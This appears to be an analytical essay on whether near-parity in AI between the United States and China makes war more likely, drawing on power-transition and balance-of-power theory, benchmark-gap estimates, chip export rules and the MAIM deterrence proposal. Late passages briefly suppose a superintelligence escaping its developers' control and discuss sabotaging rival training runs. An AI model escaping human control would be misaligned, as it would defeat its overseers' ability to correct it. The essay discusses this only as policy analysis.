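# Does near-parity between AI powers make war more likely? Power-transition and balance-of-power theories applied to the United States and China

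## The dispute over parity and war, and where the United States and China stand in AI

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether two great powers are more likely to fight when they are evenly matched or when one is clearly ahead. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, because companies in the United States and China are both working toward AI that can do the work of AI researchers, and they may get there within months of each other.

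Two schools of thought disagree about whether parity makes war more likely. Power-transition theorists, who follow the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, expect war when a rising state catches up with the dominant one, because the rising state can now hope to win and the dominant one can see its position slipping. They think clear superiority keeps the peace, since the weaker state is afraid to fight and the stronger one does not need to. Balance-of-power theorists argue that parity keeps the peace, because two states of about equal strength each risk losing, whereas a much stronger state can attack its rival at little risk.

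### The terms

Several of the words in this dispute have looser meanings in the newspapers than in the scholarship.

- *Power* is a state's ability to get its way against the resistance of others. Scholars usually measure it by population, economic output and armed forces. A country that can build warships faster than its enemy can sink them has a good deal of it, even if its fleet is small today.
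- *Parity* is rough equality of national power between two states. Britain and Germany, for instance, had economies of about the same size in 1913.
- *Preponderance* is a clear superiority in power of one state over its rival, such as the United States had over Spain in 1898.
- A *power transition* is the process in which a rising state catches up with the dominant state and may overtake it. The United States caught up with Britain and passed it in the decades around 1900, and the two did not fight over it.
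- A *preventive attack* is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon at some later date.
- A *pre-emptive attack* answers a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the morning of June 5, 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack really was.
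- *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A single system that could stand in for a company's lawyers as well as its chemists would qualify.
- A *takeoff* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research, so that capabilities rise much faster than before. If a laboratory's AI agents got through a year of experiments in a month, and the results made the next agents faster still, that laboratory would be in one.

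### Three things "near-tie" can mean

Strictly, a near-tie means that two rivals reach a given level of AI capability within months of each other. Writers on the AI race are often less precise and switch between equal models, equal national power and equal rates of change, though one of these can exist without the others.

Suppose two states finish equally good models in the same month, but the larger state has five times as much computing power. It can run five times as many copies of its model to design weapons or build the next model, so it gets more power from its model. Now suppose the larger state's computing power doubles every year and the smaller state's doubles every six months. The five-to-one ratio then halves each year, and the smaller state catches up after about two years and four months (the solution of 2<sup>t</sup> = 5, with t in years). At that moment the two states have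 equal models and equal computing power, but a year later the smaller state will have twice as much computing power as its rival.

Power-transition and balance-of-power theories both make predictions about national power, so a close race on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI models) is not yet evidence for either. Those who think speed matters more than the balance of power also need growth rates, but almost all measurements of the US-China gap are of model quality.

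### The gap between the models

Evaluators usually express the gap as a lag in months. They find the American model that roughly matches the best Chinese model and count the time between their releases.

In the spring, the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by then. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results into one score per model, CAISI used a psychometric method that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θ<sub>i</sub>, each task j has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ<sub>i</sub>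 − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ converts any number into a probability. On a rescaled axis, the fitted capabilities were 800 for DeepSeek V4 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. Every 200 points triple the odds of success, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ because they use different tests. The models are nearly level in competition mathematics (97 percent against 100 on one contest), but on a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI's estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, and two of them are not public, which makes it hard for developers to train on their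 answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a similar gap over a longer period. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That average covers several years, though, and the gap changed in 2026.

On July 16 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the United States led by six to 12 months. K3 debuted at the top of a ranking in which people vote on web-page code, ahead of the newest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects lowered the estimated gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

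China has erased the American lead in web-page code, but not in advanced mathematics, and it appears to trail in hacking too. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models come close to 90, as The Decoder noted. Within a week of K3's release, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had run it on a simulated attack against a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software engine behind the Chrome browser, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20. These were preliminary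 tests on a narrow set of tasks, and the institutes did not convert the results into a lag in months.

Two other measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which users can reach only through their developer. The leading open models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones American, so the gap between them roughly tracks the national gap, though it would miss a strong closed model from a Chinese company. Since January 2026, the best open models have lagged by four months on average on Epoch AI's index. For hacking skills alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

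Other published figures make the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 had the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Such percentages depend heavily on the scale of the test. As K3 shows, two models can be 3 percent apart on one ranking and 50 points apart on hard mathematics. Converting the 3 percent into a length of time also requires knowing how fast scores on that ranking rise.

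Together, these estimates suggest that China's released models trail American ones by three to eight months in the second half of 2026. The lag is shorter for everyday coding and longer for research mathematics and serious hacking. This is a near-tie by the definition above. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the best supported, but it predates K3.

China's closeness to the United States in AI may depend partly on American models. In a joint report on Chinese models in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accepted that they perform near the frontier but concluded that much of the apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. This is done through distillation, in which a developer puts a great many questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. The committee wants tougher policy, so it has reasons to stress this, and how much of the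 progress distillation explains is hard to establish from outside. But if the committee is even half right, the tie will last only as long as American developers keep releasing their models and fail to block the copying. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, published in September, Chan and Castillo (2026) quote Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, who told the Associated Press that the gap is "narrow and fragile".

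The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Since reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. A follower seven months behind is 3.5 points behind at the slower pace and about 8 at the faster one. In a takeoff, the pace would rise again, and a seven-month lag would mean an even larger gap.

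### Chips and computing power

The two countries are further apart in resources than in models. The Stanford index that found the models 2.7 percent apart also found the United States ahead in private AI investment, at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global. Since October 2022, the US government has also restricted China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Developers need computing power both to train a model and to run copies of it at scale.

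The restrictions left a large gap because a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could rent time on the same chip in a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, moved to close this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule's stated purpose is to stop anyone from getting around the existing limits by computing remotely through third countries (BIS, 2026).

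The law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of chip speed, summed over one site or several that operate as one. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier developer trains on. The test depends on the customer's nationality, so it applies equally to data centers in Johor and Frankfurt. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Because of worries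 about smuggling, the rule also requires licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers.

It is too early for anyone to have measured an effect, but *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. A total loss is far from certain, because licenses and smaller sites below the threshold may leave some access open.

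Still, such a delay would add three months to Moonshot's average lag behind the American frontier, even if every new model were as good relative to the frontier as before. If each model arrives four months behind and the company makes no further progress until its next release, releases every six months produce a lag that ranges from four months to ten and averages seven. With releases every 12 months, the lag ranges from four months to 16 and averages ten. With less computing power, the new models would probably also be worse. Other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between releases, but the rule applies to them too. American developers are meanwhile tightening access to their models, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* treats the two restrictions together as a threat to the methods on which Chinese developers have long relied.

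The rule affects how quickly China's models improve, but China keeps the models it already has. Two states with near-equal models in November 2026 could therefore be improving at quite different rates.

### Unreleased models

All of these lags compare publicly available models, but developers hold finished models back for varying lengths of time before releasing them. The true lag between two developers is the measured lag, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does. If an American company holds a model back for three months, a Chinese company releases its model two weeks after finishing it, and the release dates are four months apart, the true lag is six and a half months.

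Release dates probably understate the US lead over China in AI. A forum thread from the spring of 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, notes that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April and scored slightly above a model Anthropic had released in February, which suggests a gap of two months. But Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, while Moonshot had likely finished K2.6 only a couple of weeks before releasing it. The thread therefore estimates the real gap at about six months. This is an outsider's guess, especially about Moonshot's schedule, and the gap could be smaller if a Chinese laboratory or military program has a stronger model it hasn't released.

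The two governments would be least certain of each other's position in AI at the start of a takeoff, when it matters most. A takeoff would begin with models that a company uses internally to speed up its own research, possibly long before it sells them. Public leaderboards would not show the other country's position at that point, so each government would have to rely on intelligence or guess.

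## The case that a rival drawing level brings war

Power-transition theory began as an account of how industrialization changed world politics. Organski introduced it in 1958 in his textbook *World Politics*. He thought a balance of power made war more likely, contrary to the usual view at the time that it kept the peace.

### Organski's argument

Organski saw international politics as a hierarchy, whereas many theorists start from anarchy, in which no government stands above states and each must look after itself. One dominant state sits at the top, with the other great powers below it and the smaller states below them. In 1989 he and Jacek Kugler compared this hierarchy to domestic politics, where everyone knows who is in charge and groups compete over shares. *Power Transition*, Organski's encyclopedia article from the 1960s, describes an international order as a fairly stable set of relationships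 with recognized leaders, a recognized division of wealth and power, and recognized rules of trade, diplomacy and war. Britain once led the dominant order, and the United States succeeded it. The leading state and its allies made most of the rules while they were on top, so the rules tend to suit them.

The hierarchy changes because countries industrialized at different times and so grow at different rates. Organski divides each country's rise into three stages. In the stage of potential power, a country such as India, his example, may have a huge population but can do little with it, because most people farm to feed themselves and the government is weak. In the stage of transitional growth, which the Soviet Union had just been through, the country industrializes. Output per person climbs, falling death rates swell the population, and the state gets better at taxing and organizing its people.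 In the stage of power maturity, which the United States and western Europe had reached, a country keeps getting richer, but more slowly, and loses relative power to the countries behind it that are still growing fast.

Only a large country that industrializes late can threaten the leader. Singapore industrialized as thoroughly as any country, but it is too small to become the dominant power. A country with four times the leader's population needs only a quarter of the leader's output per person to match its total output. If that country starts at half the leader's total output and grows by 6 percent a year while the leader grows by 2 percent, it catches up in 18 years. The leader can do little to stop this, because the growth happens inside the other country's borders.

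Catching up does not by itself bring war. The United States passed Britain peacefully, and Organski points out that it rose within the British-led order, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union led competing orders. A latecomer is dangerous when it is dissatisfied, meaning it thinks the existing order gives it less than its due (scholars disagree about how to measure dissatisfaction). The countries that industrialized earlier have already divided up the markets and positions of influence, and the latecomer asks for a larger share. If they refuse, it now has the means to try force.

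As two states near parity, both governments gain reasons for war. The challenger can hope to win, and the dominant state may decide that if war is coming, it is better to fight soon. Organski thought the challenger was more likely to start the war. He says that in the hundred years before he wrote, challengers started the major wars as they approached equality but before they reached it.

That timing is odd because a challenger that is growing faster should wait. In ten years it could win more easily or get its way without fighting. The dominant state has a reason to hurry, and the political scientist Robert Powell's later models place the motive for war with that state. Organski mentions that nationalism often runs high in industrializing countries, which might make a challenger impatient, but he does not develop the point.

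### Why preponderance should keep the peace

When one state is far ahead, neither side has much reason to fight. The weaker state may hate the rules, but it would lose a war over them. The stronger state would win, but it already has most of what victory could bring and can usually get the rest through pressure.

Organski's main example of peace under a leading power, the century of British leadership from 1815 to 1914, is debatable. Britain had the strongest navy and the most advanced industry, but its army was small by continental standards, and it fought Russia in the Crimea during that century. The wider record of great-power wars is a better test than any single century.

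Organski also argued that balancing no longer worked. Eighteenth-century kings could switch sides freely, so when one gained a province, the others could ally against him. Industrial countries, he thought, are too closely tied to their partners by trade and military arrangements to change sides whenever the balance of power shifts. An alliance is also a poor response to a rival that gains power through industrial growth at home, for example by doubling its steel output.

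Power-transition theory leads to conservative policy advice. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, the political scientist Joshua Goldstein explains that the best guarantee of peace, on this view, is to protect the status quo, so the United States should resist any erosion of its lead. *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* (Kim and Gates, 2015) notes that Organski himself predicted China's remarkable rise in 1958 but was cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

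### Gilpin: power moves faster than its rewards

Everyone can see a power transition coming, so the dominant state could avoid the war Organski describes by conceding a little more each year, which would keep the challenger's grievances from piling up. War follows only if something stops the dominant state from conceding in time.

In "Hegemonic War and International Change," a chapter of his 1981 book *War and Change in World Politics*, the Princeton political scientist Robert Gilpin distinguishes the distribution of power from the arrangements that rest on it: prestige, territory, the rules of the system, and who does what in the world economy. These arrangements keep favoring the old leader after uneven growth has eroded the power that supported them. A state might start with 10 percent of the world's power and 10 percent of the benefits, and a generation later have 30 percent of the power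 but only 13 percent of the benefits. Gilpin argues that such a state sees more to gain from changing the system and less to lose by trying. If nobody closes the gap peacefully, the system changes anyway, in the past usually through a war over who would lead it.

The lag is visible today at the International Monetary Fund, where China has about 6 percent of the votes and the United States has about 16.5, although China's economy is well over half the size of the American one. Changing those shares takes an 85 percent majority, so the United States can veto any change. The two countries are unlikely to fight over voting shares, but they might fight over Taiwan, which is much harder to divide.

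Gilpin's version also covers much more history than Organski's. He took the idea from Thucydides, who wrote about Athens and Sparta, and argued that uneven growth of power drives international relations in every age. Industrialization is only one cause of uneven growth, and AI could be another.

### AI as a source of national power

Power-transition theorists trace national power to demographic, economic and political capacity. The preprint *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), posted in August through the American Political Science Association, argues that AI belongs in the theory because it is a general-purpose technology that changes all three. Discussions of AI and war often treat AI as a weapon or as one industry among many, which the preprint argues misses what matters most for the rivalry between the United States and China. Its argument is conceptual and does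 not estimate how large the effects will be.

Researchers in this school often calculate a country's power by multiplying its population, its output per person, and its political capacity (how well its government can draw resources from society and use them). AI could change each factor.

- *Population.* If AI agents and robots can do a worker's job, a country can add to its workforce without waiting 20 years for children to grow up. This would matter a great deal to China, whose population the United Nations expects to fall by 55 percent by 2100.
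- *Output per person.* This is the most familiar effect, and the one economists have modeled.
- *Political capacity.* AI could help a government collect taxes, plan and keep watch on its citizens. But a government also needs access to the AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, compares the $3.3 billion that Washington put into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The strongest American models belong to companies, and Washington would have to buy, borrow or commandeer them.

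Because the factors multiply, a country that raised each of the three by a quarter would nearly double its power (1.25<sup>3</sup> is about 1.95).

OpenAI researchers reached a similar view in a February 2026 paper, for which they interviewed former defense secretaries and national security advisers. According to Laird's summary in *AI and International Security* (2026), they expect AI's largest effects on security to come from changes in the foundations of national power rather than from autonomous weapons or hacking.

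### Two ways AI could shift the balance

If AI multiplied American and Chinese power by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change. Organski made the same point about industry: if the whole world had industrialized at once and at the same speed, the distribution of power need not have shifted greatly. On this theory, the danger depends on whether one country gains more national power from its models than the other does, and a near-tie between the models is not dangerous in itself.

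China might draw level with the United States even with slightly worse models, if it put them to work faster, in more factories and with more electricity behind them. If China had 70 percent of American power and grew by 4 percent a year while the United States grew by 2, it would draw level in about 18 years. If AI raised those rates to 10 and 5 percent, it would take less than eight. Power-transition theorists would find this alarming, because a large and arguably dissatisfied challenger would be quickly catching up with a dominant state that could see it coming.

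AI could also restore American preponderance. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) provides the best estimates of this effect. Its economic model divides the world into 17 regions, each of which can adopt the most automated production methods available each year. Without an AI boom, China and the United States end the century almost level, with 14.9 and 14.4 percent of world output. With what the economists call transformative AI, the United States has 25.3 percent and China 16.9.

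The mechanism is the price of labor. Automated production uses more capital and fewer workers, so it pays best where wages are high and capital is cheap. American firms therefore adopt it early, while Chinese firms, whose workers are cheaper, rationally put it off. Meanwhile, the world's savings flow to the places that are automating. Two of the three economists had earlier projected that transformative AI would make the American economy 71 percent larger in 2050 and leave world output nearly unchanged.

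Later researchers in Organski's school usually consider two states at parity when the challenger has 80 to 120 percent of the dominant state's power. Measured by output alone, China would be at 103 percent of the United States in 2100 without transformative AI and at 67 percent with it. On this theory, AI would therefore make war between them less likely at the end of the century.

I would not lean on these figures too hard, a cautious reader might say, and the economists supply some of the reasons.

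Under the United Nations' 2017 population forecast, the same model gave China 25.6 percent of world output in 2100 and the United States 11.2 percent. Over the next seven years, lower forecasts of Chinese births erased that lead. Without an AI boom, ending immigration would reduce the American share from 14.4 percent to 9.2 percent. The model also assumes that the United States keeps a technological edge all century, though that edge is much of what the two countries are competing over. It represents "transformative AI" as a rise in capital's share of American income from 34 percent to 60 percent by 2050, a far gentler change than a takeoff.

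The two countries' starting positions are also disputed. China's economy is still smaller than America's at market exchange rates, but adjusted for local prices it has been larger for about a decade. By the second measure, an American recovery would bring the two countries back to parity before the United States became preponderant. The political scientist Michael Beckley doubts that China is overtaking the United States in the first place. He told Tufts Now (2026) that the emergence of rising powers has stalled, and that China faces economic and demographic problems.

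Cuihong Cai of Fudan University accepts that AI intensifies competition over resources and rules but expects it to stop short of pure confrontation. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap* (2025), Cai argues that shared supply chains, shared risks and ties between technical communities restrain the two countries. But both governments are cutting these ties. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips and, since November 2026, has also required licenses for chips bound for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Cai also advises Beijing to build up its technological autonomy, which would further weaken the supply-chain ties.

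### The argument for a large American lead

Some people in the AI industry have reached a conclusion much like Organski's, mostly without using his theory. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to compress decades of military research into a few years. He pointed to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

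Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years instead of two months, chiefly for safety. The longer lead would let it stop for six months in the middle of a takeoff to check that its systems were under control, while the shorter one would force it to race. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

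Anthropic set out its position in more detail in *2028*, published in May 2026, which describes two scenarios for that year. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and blocked distillation, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and its advantage deters aggression. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up the difference by adopting them faster across the economy and the military. Anthropic wants a lead well above the present gap of three to eight months. It has a commercial interest in these policies because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

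Both arguments share Organski's central claim that a large lead deters and a close race is dangerous. Anthropic also wants democracies to use their lead to set the rules and norms for AI, as the dominant state does in Organski's hierarchy. Anthropic's second scenario resembles a power transition, because China gains national power by adopting AI even though Chinese models stay slightly behind.

But much of Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's reasoning doesn't come from Organski. They worry about a close race partly because companies would cut corners on safety, a danger that would exist even if neither government considered war. They also care whether the leader is a democracy, whereas Organski's theory depends on whether the challenger is satisfied, and a democracy can be dissatisfied too. They measure the lead in months between models, while his theory concerns the power of whole countries.

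The largest difference is over how the leader gets ahead. Organski described the peace that comes with a preponderance that already exists, whereas Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to create one, partly by slowing the rival down. In power-transition theory, slowing the rival could both lower and raise the risk of war. Chip controls may keep China from reaching parity, but they are also a rule, written by the dominant state, that holds back the challenger's growth, and few things seem more likely to make a state dissatisfied. China will resent the controls whether or not they work, and if they fail it will also be strong, which is the combination Organski feared most.

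The nuclear nonproliferation regime, which Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent for offering a deal from a position of strength, is less encouraging than he suggests. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and helped draft the text. Anthropic likewise holds that talks with China on AI safety will go best when the United States has a large advantage. That is possible, but the nuclear case is evidence against it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in the newsletter ChinAI, goes further and accuses the company of treating such beliefs as articles of faith.

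### Can a theory of decades explain a shift over months?

Organski thought his theory applied only from about 1750, when industrialization began, until perhaps 2050, when he guessed every country would have finished industrializing. The United States completed its period of rapid industrial growth long ago, and China is well into its own. A critic can fairly say that the theory's three stages have little bearing on two industrial countries competing over software.

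Organski partly anticipated this. He wrote that automation might give mature countries "a further burst of power" and prolong their superiority, which is close to what Benzell and his colleagues find for the United States. He added that automation would eventually destroy the nation-state, but did not explain how. More importantly, his explanation of war depends on uneven growth, and industry was the cause of uneven growth that he knew. He compared such growth to a race in which one runner after another breaks into a brief sprint. A technology that reached two countries at different times, or that one of them used better, would also make their growth uneven. Gilpin's version never depended on industry, so it needs no adjustment.

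The speed of the change is harder to deal with. How long two states spend near parity depends on the difference in their growth rates:

| Challenger's growth per year | Dominant state's growth per year | Time from 80 to 120 percent of its power |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 21 years |
| 10% | 5% | 9 years |
| 50% | 20% | 1.8 years |

The last row is extreme, but Aschenbrenner thought growth in the tens of percent a year was plausible after superintelligence. If the two countries spend less time near parity, a crisis has less time to turn into a war, but they also have less time to renegotiate, and Gilpin's gap between power and benefits would open almost at once.

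In Organski's account, a country grows, asks for a larger share, is refused and only then turns to force, which takes years. A state that gained its power over a few months would hardly have time to ask. The best reply is that China and the United States have been through much of this already. They have argued over Taiwan for decades and over chips since 2022. If China is dissatisfied now, it would need only the means to act, which a sudden gain in power could provide.

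That reply works for a challenger that already has a grievance, but it depends on a lead in AI turning quickly into national power. If that takes five or ten years, because factories, power stations and armies take that long to build, a gap of months between two models matters little and the theory applies over roughly its usual timescale. If it takes a year or two, each government would be acting on guesses about the other's unreleased models, and fear of the next few months could matter more to them than who was ahead.

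## The case that a balance between two AI powers keeps the peace

Organski thought a much stronger state has no need to fight, because its rival will concede. Balance-of-power theorists answer that repeated concessions will lead the stronger state to demand more.

*Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996) explains how the two arguments fit together. Suppose two states share a fishing ground, and the stronger one asks the weaker for a tenth of its waters. The weaker the second state is, the more likely it is to hand them over, as Organski expected. But the stronger state knows this, so it asks for a quarter or a half instead. At some point the weaker state may prefer a war it will probably lose to a settlement that leaves it with almost nothing. A wider gap in power could therefore either raise or lower the risk of war.

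When two powers are about equal, both keep their demands small. Each government knows that the other could refuse a demand and would have about an even chance of winning the war that followed. Even the winner of a war between great powers is likely to lose a lot, so neither government has much reason to ask for something the other would fight to keep.

Quincy Wright, whose *A Study of War* was one of the first large statistical works on the subject, applied this reasoning to a world of only two states. As Powell quotes him, he expected great instability unless the two were nearly equal or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross. The Pacific separates the United States and China, which makes an invasion of either close to impossible. But it does not protect Taiwan, which is about 130 kilometers from the Chinese coast at the nearest point, or stop a cyberattack. On Wright's reasoning,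 stability still requires the two countries to be nearly equal.

Arnold Wolfers, another scholar of the early Cold War, thought a balance that restrains every nation might preserve peace better in the long run than the dominance of nations "deemed peace-loving at the time". The same argument could also be made against Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, who would trust democracies with a large lead in AI. If a democracy elected a more aggressive government, a strong rival would still restrain it.

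Powell's model supports neither balance-of-power theory nor power-transition theory. Its result is close to Gilpin's view that war becomes more likely as the division of benefits between states diverges from the division of power. Equal power is therefore safest only if the two states already divide the benefits about equally. Voting shares at the International Monetary Fund suggest that China and the United States do not.

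### Two powers without allies to rely on

In histories of Europe, "balance of power" usually refers to coalitions. If five countries are about equally strong and one tries to dominate the rest, the other four can combine against it. The more great powers there are, and the more equal they are, the more such coalitions could form. With only two great powers, none can form, because there is no third to join. Organski's complaint that industrial countries cannot easily change allies is therefore a problem for the coalition argument, but not for the argument that equals make smaller demands.

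Kenneth Waltz, the most influential balance-of-power theorist of the Cold War, thought two powers were better off not depending on allies. His example in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) is the start of the First World War. Germany depended on Austria-Hungary, its main ally, so when Austria-Hungary marched, Germany had to follow. By contrast, when Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because American security did not depend on theirs.

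Two powers also watch each other closely, because neither can leave a threat for anyone else to deal with. Among several great powers, each can hope that another will act, and an aggressor can hope that its enemies will not unite in time. Waltz accepted that watching each other this closely leads two powers to overreact, but he thought overreaction was less dangerous than miscalculation, since at worst it wasted money on weapons and perhaps led to limited wars.

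That view understates the harm of limited wars, which killed millions of people in Korea and Vietnam. Overreaction could also do more harm in an AI race than it did in the Cold War. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to pull ahead might order its companies to skip safety tests, or it might sabotage a data center that was doing nothing unusual.

Waltz thought that trading so little helped keep the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union, because it gave them fewer occasions to quarrel. Cai argues, by contrast, that shared supply chains restrain Washington and Beijing. If Waltz was right, the two governments may be making their relationship safer as they cut those ties, though they also quarrel about the cuts.

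Waltz's argument is mostly about the number of great powers. Mearsheimer (1990), in *Back to the Future*, adds that two powers are safest when they are equal. He attributes the long peace in Europe after 1945 to the presence of only two major powers, their rough equality in military strength, and their large nuclear arsenals. He argues that inequality makes war more likely because it gives the stronger state a better chance of successful aggression. As evidence, he cites the leading states that tried to dominate Europe, including France under Louis XIV and Napoleon and Germany in both world wars.

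He also thinks two powers tend to become equal. A state with allies may rely on their strength, but the weaker of two powers can catch up only by building up its own. The Soviet Union did this after 1945, and China is doing it now by developing its own chips and models.

Mearsheimer acknowledges that a balance doesn't guarantee deterrence, because a state sometimes finds a strategy that wins without superior numbers. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although the Allies had at least as many tanks. An unexpected cyberweapon might similarly let one of two equal AI powers win. He also concedes that his case for two-power systems is mainly deductive, since Europe had no such system before 1945. The earlier examples he mentions, Athens and Sparta, and Rome and Carthage, were warlike. And because all three of the conditions he credits for the peace were present during the Cold War,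 nobody can tell from it how much equality contributed.

Mearsheimer is closer to Organski than he first appears, because one of his exceptions to the claim that inequality is dangerous is a state so strong that nobody can challenge it. He says such a state would be very secure, but that states rarely become that strong because others resist them on the way. Both theorists could be right, since Organski was comparing parity with a large lead and Mearsheimer with a moderate one. The risk of war would then be highest somewhere between parity and a large lead, for instance when one state has a third more power than the other.

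There may also be more than two great powers today. India's World reports that Mearsheimer himself, in a 2026 article, calls the system since 2017 multipolar. The United States and China are still the only countries at the frontier of AI, but Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of building the best models. If the United States pulled far ahead, Russia would have as much to fear as China would, and the two might work together to stop it.

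### If both countries enter a takeoff together

In a takeoff, balance-of-power theorists would most fear a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep its lead. If neither country can get one, neither has much to gain by striking. Suppose American AI systems design a better missile defense and Chinese systems find a way around it six weeks later. An attack in the meantime would be a gamble, and a government that waited would lose little, because its own systems were improving as fast as its rival's.

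Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either country could get so far ahead, partly because the two are probably only months apart. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a small lead could become a huge one if AI took over AI research entirely.

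The value of a head start depends on how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up is twelvefold, a country that starts three months before its rival will have made three years' worth of progress by the time the rival starts. That is at the top of the range that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. With a threefold speed-up, the same head start yields nine months' worth, which may be too little to matter once each side has to turn designs into weapons.

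A near-tie is a balance only if the takeoff is fairly slow. In a fast takeoff, a balance would require the two countries to start within a week or two of each other, and each government to know that the other had started. A government that wrongly thought it was falling behind would feel the same pressure to strike as one that was.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which would preserve a balance even if the two countries were not equal. The paper starts from the view that no great power would allow a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Other states would therefore have reason to sabotage the project, and if every government expects this, none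 should try to gain sole control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotage would be a response to a bid for a "strategic monopoly", which most AI development is not. It focuses most on deterring an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI does AI research with no people involved. Today's researchers use AI heavily, but they still direct the work.

The threatened responses form a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which a government uses to learn what its rival is building. The next rungs, in order, are covert sabotage that degrades a training run, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers. At the top, a state could threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to discuss this ladder in advance so that a state does not mistake a minor act of sabotage for the start of a war.

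MAIM depends on three conditions:

- *Each state can see what the other is doing.* Spies and satellites would do much of this at first. Later, the two might agree to inspections, with AI systems doing some of the checking so that inspectors don't learn trade secrets.
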